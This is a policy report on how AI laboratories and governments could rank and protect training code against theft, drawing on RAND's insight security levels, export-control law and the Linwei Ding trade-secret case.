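Changes in chip policy can also make stolen code more useful to the thief. Within days, Washington can license more chips or Beijing can admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, but nobody can take back a stolen repository. A company with few Nvidia chips might steal Hopper kernels today, get little use from them at first, and run them at full speed a year later on chips that both governments have approved.

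## Choosing which codebases a laboratory should protect first

The most detailed public guide to protecting a laboratory's know-how is the RAND study of algorithmic insights, which sets out what it would take to keep them from attackers of different strengths. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately don't say which insights deserve that protection, because they think the answer depends on matters outside the study, such as the competition a company faces and how soon others would discover the insight themselves. Any ranking of training code by priority is therefore an inference beyond their work.

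### RAND's framework for protecting know-how

The researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten in person and ten in writing. The researchers later interviewed eight experts at length. The experts rated how feasible each method of theft would be for each class of attacker, and how well particular defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted any security level that looked too weak or too strong.

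The study lists 44 methods of theft, or attack vectors. It takes 38 from an earlier RAND study of model weights and adds six that matter more for know-how. The six include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees, and drawing a researcher into a seemingly innocent conversation. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit several of the 44, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

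Most of the experts worked in security and only one had expertise in AI research, so the study is better evidence about how secrets leak than about how much the defenses would slow a research team.

Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks. Size is the amount of information a thief has to take. Access is the number of people who need the insight. Medium is where it exists, such as in code, in documents or in someone's memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the finished model. Transferability (how easily the insight works with other models, tasks or hardware) and shelf life affect what it is worth to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. For example, the idea behind the transformer was valuable but could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

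The framework has five insight security levels (ISLs), each designed to stop a stronger attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Main additions | Effect on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days | Monitoring of devices and networks | Almost none |
| ISL2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff | Slight |
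| ISL3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, monitored transfers, company devices only | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state agency, with 100 people and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, offline networks, two-person access | Large, including limits on travel and on where people work |
| ISL5 | A top-priority state operation, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, staff confined to one compartment | Severe, with no remote work and possibly housing on site |

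The main principle is compartmentalization: dividing know-how among separate groups so that one spy or one stolen password exposes only part of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional data researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe's efficiency depends on the mixture of data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the head of the recipe team gives her a summary instead. At ISL3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two teams triggers an alert. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy has a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary reaches her on a storage device under a two-person rule.

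The example may understate how much compartments hinder research, because a summary answers her question completely. A researcher investigating why a training run is failing may not know in advance which details matter.

### A procedure for ranking code

A laboratory can rank its code in five steps.

1. Sort the code by how much it depends on particular hardware, and note which documents and people hold the same ideas.
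2. List the likely thieves, with the chips and skills that each has.
3. Estimate how much each theft would add to each rival's effective compute, and for how long.
4. Estimate how far extra protection would lower the chance of that theft.
5. Give each insight a security level, and set a date for repeating the exercise.

A fictional laboratory has five repositories and faces the three rivals described earlier, each with 100 units of computing power. The score for a theft is the extra computing work the rival gets from it over the following year, measured in unit-months. The score comes from the earlier formula for the value of a theft, with an allowance for delay, and all the inputs are assumptions.

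| Repository | Gain for the thief | Delay before the thief can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Short document of training settings | 20% on every chip | 1 month |
| Reinforcement learning pipeline | 15% on every chip | 2 months on Nvidia chips, 4 on others |
| Blackwell kernels | 20% on Blackwell chips, 10% on others after porting | None on Blackwell chips, 6 months on others |
| Hardware-neutral training framework | 10% on every chip | 1 month on Nvidia chips, 4 on others |
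| TPU-only cluster code | 2% on every chip, from reading it | 6 months |

All of the renter's chips are Blackwell. The mixed holder has 17 units of Blackwell chips, and the domestic-chip user has 10. The kernels add 3.4 units on the mixed holder's Blackwell chips for 12 months, which is 41 unit-months. Porting them to its other 83 units adds 8.3 units for the remaining six months, or another 50 unit-months, for a total score of 91.

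The last three columns of the next table show what happens if AI agents make porting easy. Porting the kernels then takes one month and preserves 90% of their gain. The pipeline and the framework are as quick to use on Chinese chips as on Nvidia's. A thief can also translate the TPU code instead of just reading it, and gains 5% after a month.

| Repository | Renter | Mixed holder | Domestic-chip user | Renter, cheap porting | Mixed holder, cheap porting | Domestic-chip user, cheap porting |
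|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings document | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Reinforcement learning pipeline | 150 | 138 | 123 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Blackwell kernels | 240 | 91 | 78 | 240 | 205 | 202 |
| Hardware-neutral framework | 110 | 98 | 83 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| TPU-only cluster code | 12 | 12 | 12 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The kernels' rank varies the most. They rank first for the renter and fourth for the other two rivals, though they rise to second for both if porting is easy. The settings document always ranks first or second.

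The kernels' score also depends on how good the rival's own kernels are. If the renter's engineers are skilled enough that the stolen kernels add only 4.3%, the score falls from 240 to 52, and the kernels drop to fourth place for the renter too.

Scoring each repository separately undervalues the framework. If it includes tests that compare results across chips, a thief who takes it along with the kernels might port them in three months instead of six. The kernels would then be worth 105 unit-months to the domestic-chip user instead of 78. The framework accounts for the extra 27, so its value in such a theft rises from 83 to 110.

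The low score for the TPU code applies only to rivals without TPUs. A thief might have another buyer in mind, or might not know what will be useful. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Google engineer convicted of stealing hardware designs and training software, so someone has already stolen hardware-specific work from Google.

### Three views of what should come first

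#### Portable recipes

One view is that a laboratory should protect its recipes first, because they help every rival and leak easily. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, measures the security of a laboratory's secrets by whether an attacker could steal one of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. A frontier model's weights, by comparison, take up about two terabytes. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American company had fairly broad access to such insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might get some of them. These are a forecaster's estimates from April 2025, but they are consistent with RAND's finding that small insights are hard to contain.

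The scores support this view even for the renter. The kernels score only 9% higher than the settings document, so the document is the bigger expected loss unless the kernels are almost as likely to leak as the document.

The document may leak whatever the laboratory does, which weakens the case for protecting it first. Money should go where it prevents the most damage. Suppose strict compartments cut the document's chance of leaking in a year from 30% to 20%, while the same effort cuts the kernels' chance from 10% to 2%. Against the renter, protecting the document would save 22 unit-months on average and protecting the kernels would save 19, so the document should come first. If compartments cut the document's chance only to 25%, protecting it would save 11, and the kernels should come first. Against the domestic-chip user, the document should come first in both cases, because protecting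 the kernels would save only 6.

#### The complete Nvidia stack

Others would first protect the complete, working Nvidia stack: the kernels, communication code, parallelism plan and the settings that make them work together. Someone renting a Blackwell cluster could run all of it almost unchanged, which would save months of tuning. The scores leave out much of this benefit because each repository is scored as if it were stolen on its own.

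A codebase is also easier to protect than an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that large, complex innovations are harder to steal, and nobody can memorize tens of thousands of lines of code. A laboratory can watch for large transfers and forbid removable drives, which should protect a codebase better than a page of settings.

However, the strongest Chinese laboratories already write good Nvidia code, and much of the stack becomes outdated when the thief or the laboratory changes chips. The case for protecting Nvidia-specific code is strongest when the potential thief is a company with plenty of Blackwell chips but less experienced engineers. Such companies may become rarer if the November rule reduces foreign rentals, unless smuggling replaces the lost access.

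#### One level for everything

A third option is to protect all training code equally, because one repository often contains all of these things. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to five people cited in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use an AI agent to search it. OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

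A single level of protection is simple to run and avoids the risk of misclassifying a valuable file. It also fits a warning from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who refuse to match particular controls to particular types of insight. The same recipe may exist as code, in a document and in its developers' memories, so a control designed for one form leaves the others exposed.

Choosing the security level is difficult. ISL2 is too weak for a recipe that a foreign intelligence service wants, while ISL4 would impose travel limits and two-person approval on people who maintain ordinary data-cleaning scripts. When both kinds of code are in one large shared repository, the laboratory should split out the sensitive parts.

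The most defensible order is to protect every codebase at ISL2, which costs little, and then add stricter protection for recipes and reinforcement learning methods, followed by the Nvidia stack. If a likely thief has a large Blackwell cluster but weak kernels, the Nvidia stack should get stricter protection first. The laboratory should also store the recipe, the kernels and the cross-platform tests separately, so that a single stolen account doesn't provide a complete working system.

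### Matching measures to each kind of code

A laboratory can heed RAND's warning about controls and still give each insight a level, as long as that level covers every form the insight takes. The levels below suit the fictional laboratory.

| Class | Level | Most useful measures | Main cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings and research records | ISL3, with ISL4 for the few best secrets | Named access lists, summaries for other teams, marked copies | Teams repeat experiments that others have already done |
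| Reinforcement learning pipeline | ISL3 | Reward methods stored apart from the code that runs them | Engineers debug a system they can see only in part |
| Blackwell kernels | ISL3 if a rival has Blackwell chips or porting is cheap, otherwise ISL2 | Company devices only, alerts for large transfers | Performance faults take longer to trace |
| Hardware-neutral framework | ISL2, with ISL3 for the cross-platform tests | Tests in their own repository | Small, because most engineers keep their access |
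| TPU-only cluster code | ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures | Small |

A laboratory could give most researchers only the compiled version of its kernels, since they need to run the kernels but rarely to read them. This would hinder a rival that uses domestic chips, because that rival needs the source code to write an Ascend version. It would have little effect on a rival that rents Blackwell chips, since those could run the compiled file as it is. Whether the measure is worth the trouble therefore depends on which rival the laboratory is defending against.

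Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect code, data and weights while a chip is working on them, has a similar limit. It can stop a data-center operator from copying a laboratory's kernels, but not an engineer who is allowed to read them. The industry, government and research leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as their fourth most important security priority.

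At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest planting slightly altered versions of a recipe, so that a leak can be traced to the person or group that had that version. This suits short documents, which are easy to alter and hard to track in other ways. But a changed setting can spoil an experiment, so someone has to make sure honest researchers still train with the right values.

#### What compartments cost

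The best public evidence of how protecting a codebase can hinder work comes from OpenAI, which introduced a system called "tenting" while developing its o1 model. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the system as walling off code, data and even conversations between teams. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. In Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, a person familiar with the rules recalls, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the rules. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

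None of these accounts measures the slowdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open research question, and it still seems to be open. RAND's experts agreed that the higher levels would be expensive but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense. They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Most of those from the intelligence world considered these essential for defending against a state, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

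A rough calculation shows why it matters how widely a laboratory applies its compartments. Suppose its methods improve threefold a year, and compartments slow all of its research by 5%. After a year, its methods will have improved by a factor of 3^0.95, or 2.84, so its lead over a rival will be about 5% smaller than it would be without compartments. If the rival steals the settings document, the rival's effective compute rises by 20%, which cuts the lead by about 17%. On these figures, the compartments are worthwhile only if they lower the chance of the theft by at least about 32 percentage points. If they affect only a fifth of the research, a reduction of 6 or 7 points is enough.

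The calculation covers only one theft in one year, and a laboratory that leaks may lose many secrets. Even so, the calculation supports strict rules for a few insights over moderately strict rules for everyone.

Managers also notice a delay sooner than a theft, which they may never discover. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Some of OpenAI's priorities have since changed. AsiaOne reports that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

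AI assistants make compartments harder to work with than they were when RAND held its workshop. An assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one team's secrets in its suggestions to another. Restricting the assistant to one compartment makes it safer but less useful, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) calls "kind of a Catch-22". ISL4 rules out assistants that send code to an outside vendor. A laboratory can instead run its own model inside each compartment, but a model trained on a compartment's code must then be kept secret within that compartment. Kernel teams such as Moonshot's already rely heavily on AI, so restricting these tools could greatly reduce their capacity.

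#### How far laboratories have got

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article mainly about stolen weights, puts frontier companies at roughly RAND's third security level. That seems high for know-how at OpenAI, where access to the main repository was reportedly broader than the need-to-know sharing that ISL2 requires. Recent changes are more visible in buildings and hiring. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes turnstiles and closed-off areas at OpenAI and a Meta research building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for roles that monitor its own staff.

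ISL4 and ISL5 would take years of preparation and probably government help. A laboratory that expects to need them for its best recipes should start planning the buildings and staff vetting now, while it is still bringing the rest of its know-how up to ISL3.

### Mistakes in applying the ranking

Hardware lock-in is a reason to protect other code first, but it doesn't justify protecting the locked-in code below ISL2. A laboratory could easily make the mistake of counting lock-in as a security measure. It might see that its most likely thief trains on Ascends, give its Blackwell kernels a score of 78, and leave them open to every employee. In the example, easier porting raises that score to 202, and the laboratory can't prevent the change because it comes from better AI agents and Huawei's software.

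Scores also go out of date. A laboratory should rescore its codebases whenever it revises its porting estimates or changes its own chips, and also if Beijing admits the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. A codebase's score should go down once another company publishes an equivalent method, because the compartment around the original then protects nothing and still slows the people who work in it.

The third mistake is to guard the repository while the same ideas leak elsewhere. OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, though it says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. In October, federal agents charged one of its engineers with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Using the recorder and the tool did not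 require access to training code.

RAND's experts rated human sources as the most serious threat to know-how. A laboratory can unknowingly hire a spy, and Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. A researcher can also give away a secret at a conference without realizing it is secret.

A laboratory can check what its controls cover by picking one insight and listing every place where it exists. Before Moonshot published its work, the limit of −5 that made its attention kernels faster might have been in a settings file, the kernel source, a chart of experimental results, a slide for managers and the memories of everyone at the meeting. Strict controls on the kernel source would have covered only one of these five places.

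## What governments can do to protect training code

Laboratories can lock their repositories and monitor their staff, but only a government can check job applicants against intelligence files, prosecute thieves and punish foreign companies that profit from stolen secrets. A government can also restrict who may lawfully receive training code, as the United States does with chips, but American export rules currently do little to restrict access to the code.

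### Training code under US export rules

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes controls on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2026) counts commercial AI among them and adds that control is complicated because much AI software is open source. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number called an ECCN. The list includes software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. For example, the November chip rule covers both chips and their "associated software and technology", according to Morrison Foerster.

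That phrase probably doesn't cover a kernel written for an Nvidia chip, although it seems to describe one. The software and technology listed for AI chips are mainly what a company needs to design or manufacture them, and a kernel that runs on an H100 doesn't help anyone make an H100. Some entries also cover technology for the "use" of computers, but the regulations define "use" as all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and a training recipe doesn't explain how to refurbish a server.

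Unlisted code that its owner keeps private falls into a residual category called EAR99. A company can send most EAR99 items to China without a license unless the recipient or the purpose is restricted. Huawei has been on the government's list of restricted companies since 2019, so an American laboratory would need a license to send it even ordinary private code. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns in its guidance that Americans may need a license to support AI model training for companies based in China. The guidance concerns military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, so it probably doesn't apply to ordinary commercial work.

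| Material | License needed to send it to an unrestricted Chinese company? |
|---|---|
| Design files for an advanced AI chip | Yes |
| Private kernels, framework or recipe | Probably not |
| Weights of a closed frontier model | No general requirement |
| Published code | No, apart from some encryption software |

Export controls don't cover published material because anyone can already get it. FlashAttention and DeepSeek's libraries need no export license, however closely they are tuned to controlled chips. A similar exclusion covers research that scientists intend to publish, but not training methods that a laboratory keeps secret.

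Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt, and the rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form that a chip runs. Private training code probably needs no license for China, so a laboratory can generally let a Chinese engineer on a work visa read its kernels. If BIS listed the code, the engineer would need a license to read it but could still receive the compiled kernels, which are enough for a thief to use on a rented Blackwell cluster.

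The government can also act without changing the list. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order departed from earlier policy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had long held that using software on an American server was not an export if foreign users couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

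Commerce could presumably send a laboratory a similar letter about a codebase. Its legal basis would be stronger than it was for the hosted models, because copying source code to another country has always counted as an export.

### The removed classification for model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created ECCN 4E091, the first control on the weights of advanced AI models. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a license for every destination. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the classification.

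The removal doesn't change the legal status of training code, because 4E091 never covered it. The control applied to values learned during training, according to an article in the National Law Review. An engineer chooses a learning rate and writes a kernel, so neither is a learned value. The removal is also weak evidence of BIS's views on controlling code, because the agency was discarding a whole worldwide licensing system that mostly concerned chips.

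It does leave BIS without a template for controlling code, but 4E091 would have been a poor one. Its threshold counted training operations, and a better recipe lets a developer build an equally good model with fewer of them. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 1/27 of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. A rule that controlled only the code behind models above that threshold would have missed V3's recipe because of its efficiency.

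Defining controlled code by the chips it runs on would cover private Nvidia kernels but miss the training recipe, which is worth more to most rivals. It might also cover the proprietary libraries that Nvidia supplies to its customers, including Chinese companies with licensed H200s. A definition that covered recipes would have to describe what makes them valuable, and the government could hardly do that in a public regulation without revealing some of the secrets.

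The strongest argument for export controls on code is that they would help prosecutors. A thief won't apply for a license, so sending controlled code abroad would be a crime in itself, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Prosecutors would have to show that the thief knowingly broke the law, but not that the theft was meant to help a foreign government. The charges that required proof of that intent failed in the main American prosecution so far.

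### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software that made GPUs run efficiently in its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on May 21, 2022, and continued for almost a year. He took more than 1,000 files. He pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

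About three weeks after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for roughly $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan, to develop a cluster management system, which assigns work to thousands of chips. A Zhisuan document said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

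The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories.

| Hardware | Categories | What the files described |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | 3 | Instruction sets and internal specifications, the design of chips and machines, and the software that manages them |
| GPU | 2 | The design of Google's GPU machines, and the software that connects them and assigns their work |
| SmartNIC, Google's network card | 2 | A custom chip component and the networking software |

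In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* calls the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August but upheld those for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The thefts in the indictment had ended that April. The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google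 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions restored (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)), and Ding is appealing the rest (MLex's *Former Google engineer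 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

#### What the thefts suggest about hardware lock-in

Ding took detailed material about TPUs, although a Chinese start-up had little prospect of buying any. Thieves may therefore want material about hardware they can't get. Most of the files were design documents and specifications, which a reader can learn from without running anything. A cluster manager for Ascend chips has to deal with failed chips and competing jobs, just as one for TPUs does.

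Ding may also have had a use for the chip designs themselves. The Justice Department says trial evidence showed that he meant to collaborate on developing custom AI chips. Lock-in does not protect against someone who wants to build similar hardware, and the formula used earlier to value a theft leaves out this possibility. A laboratory that values its TPU material only by what it would add to a rival's existing chips will therefore undervalue it if the rival designs chips.

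The case provides little evidence about how thieves respond to chip controls. Ding began copying files in May 2022. The government first told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and H100 to China about three months later, in a letter that preceded the October rules. Ding also took files his job gave him access to. He worked on infrastructure, so the lack of training recipes among the seven categories doesn't mean he would have ignored one. Prosecutors chose the categories, so having three for TPUs and two for GPUs doesn't necessarily reflect his priorities.

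The Google engineer may not be a typical thief, either. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers. He also pitched his company at a public conference while still employed at Google. A professional spy would do neither. No published evidence establishes that the files improved anyone's computing cluster.

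#### Deterrence

The punishment may not deter someone in Ding's position. The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu offered, before any bonus or stock. An arrest also ends a career, but a laboratory can't rely on a sentence of under a year to deter insiders.

The government has also penalized the companies involved. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a start-up program that had invested in Zhisuan; and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's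 commerce ministry objected and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

Sanctions on investors could matter more than prison terms, because a start-up based on stolen files still needs money, but they would do little against a large Chinese laboratory that does not need American investors.

### Help that only a government can give

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL4 and ISL5, the RAND levels designed to resist state attackers, might require support from national security agencies. Their examples include staff vetting to government standards and isolated buildings with shielding that keeps eavesdroppers from picking up stray electronic signals. A wealthy company can pay for the shielding itself, but it needs the government to check classified records about an applicant's contacts abroad.

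Vetting would catch some false identities and undisclosed ties, but it would not have caught Ding when Google hired him, three years before his first upload. Repeated checks would be more useful against insiders whose intentions change after they are hired, but they could also lead to suspicion of everyone from one country. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). If Chinese-born researchers come to believe the same of vetting, American laboratories will lose people they need.

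Threat intelligence is cheaper and could start sooner. Google restricted the stolen files to employees whose jobs required them, logged file transfers and limited network access from China, but still took 19 months to discover the first uploads. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office. Google searched his network history only after learning that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing five weeks earlier. An agency that watched such conferences and told laboratories when their employees appeared on the program could have shortened the delay.

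The speed of the response mattered too. Google learned about the presentation on or about December 29, 2023, and the FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. A small laboratory with no contacts at the FBI might have needed longer than a week.

A government that protects training code should also secure the model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that protecting know-how requires adequate security for the weights first, because a thief can work out some of the methods from them.

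### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and the November chip rule uses it too. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

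The announced commitments don't single out training code, so whether they protect it will depend largely on the January standards. An auditor could test the relevant controls without reading any secrets, and so without becoming another person who can leak them. For example, the auditor could ask how many employees can open the document with the best training settings, or copy a harmless test file out of the repository and time the security team's response.

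Amazon, Anthropic's main training partner, isn't among the six companies. Its engineers may hold some of the code and designs that make Claude's training run well on Trainium chips. Outside audits of a laboratory will miss the copies its suppliers keep unless the standards also cover them.

### Which laboratories and code to help first

A laboratory ranks its code by how much a theft would harm it, but a government should care more about the harm to others, such as a rival military gaining a better model. The government also has to consider that several laboratories may hold the same secret, because a thief needs only one copy.

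Suppose three laboratories know the same training recipe, and each has a 20% chance of losing it to a rival this year. If the risks are independent, the rival has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of getting it. Heavy protection that cuts one laboratory's risk to 5% reduces that to 39%, while modest help that halves the risk at all three reduces it to 27%. If only one laboratory knows the recipe, heavy protection is well worth the effort because it reduces the rival's chance from 20% to 5%.

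A government should therefore give threat warnings and a quick way to reach the FBI to every company that holds frontier training code, including chip suppliers and cloud providers. Shielded buildings and government vetting are expensive, so they should first protect portable recipes and reinforcement learning methods that only one laboratory has. Private Blackwell kernels come next, but they should move up if intelligence suggests that a rival has a large Blackwell cluster. Detailed TPU and Trainium designs deserve more protection than their low score in the laboratory's ranking suggests, since China has several companies that design AI chips.

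To rank code this way, officials need to know which secrets each laboratory has, but a central list of those secrets would be a major target for theft. They could instead ask each laboratory to report only the type of each secret, how many people know it and whether the laboratory believes competitors have it too.

### Code protection when chip sales loosen

Selling more chips to a rival makes stolen code more valuable to it. In the earlier example, stealing both the recipe and the kernels is worth 68 units of computing power to the mixed holder. If new licenses bring the rival another 20 Nvidia units, the theft is worth 84. To keep the expected loss the same, the laboratory would have to reduce the chance of theft from, say, 30% to about 24%.

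The kernels would gain a third in value, from 12 units to 16, while the recipe would gain only a fifth, from 50 to 60. Governments should therefore tighten protection when they allow more chip sales, especially for kernels that run on the chips being sold. For H200s, those are a laboratory's older Hopper kernels.

BIS could help by telling laboratories' security teams which buyers it has approved. It approved the H200 licenses at least two months before Nvidia made most of the sales. Had the teams been told, they could have used that time to find old Hopper code and restrict access to it. The agency's January rule on H200 licenses does not include this step.

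The reverse doesn't follow. Protection shouldn't loosen when chip controls tighten, because a thief can keep stolen code until the controls change.

### Objections to government protection

Most of these measures would slow some research. Export controls on training code would disrupt it the most, since the deemed export rule would require licenses for many foreign engineers before they could read the code they work on. The 4E091 control on weights exempted some companies' permanent regular employees, and a code control would need a similar exemption. But that exemption would also have covered Ding while he worked at Google. A code control with the exemption would do little to keep insiders from seeing secrets, and would mainly be useful for prosecuting those who steal them.

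BIS would also have to enforce the control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* doubted that the agency had the capacity to track chips under the 2025 framework. Code would be much harder to track than chips, which are physical goods with serial numbers.

Licensing could discourage publication even if published code stayed exempt. A researcher who isn't sure whether a new kernel is controlled may decide not to release it, and a company's lawyers may make that decision for all its researchers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The argument is stronger for source code, which people write and read to exchange ideas. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the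 First Amendment protects source code. Any control on training code should therefore let researchers publish their own work without asking permission.

The complaint that government help favors large firms is partly right. The accord's signatories include some of the world's richest companies, and a university or small start-up can't afford compartments and outside auditors. If government contracts required the standards, small developers could lose business for lack of paperwork. Free warnings and basic security services for everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

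Large laboratories can afford their own encrypted laptops, guards and buildings, so taxpayers have little reason to pay for these. The government should supply what the laboratories can't buy, mainly intelligence and background checks, and could first require them to reach ISL3 at their own expense. Otherwise, a laboratory that neglected security to move faster would receive the largest subsidy.
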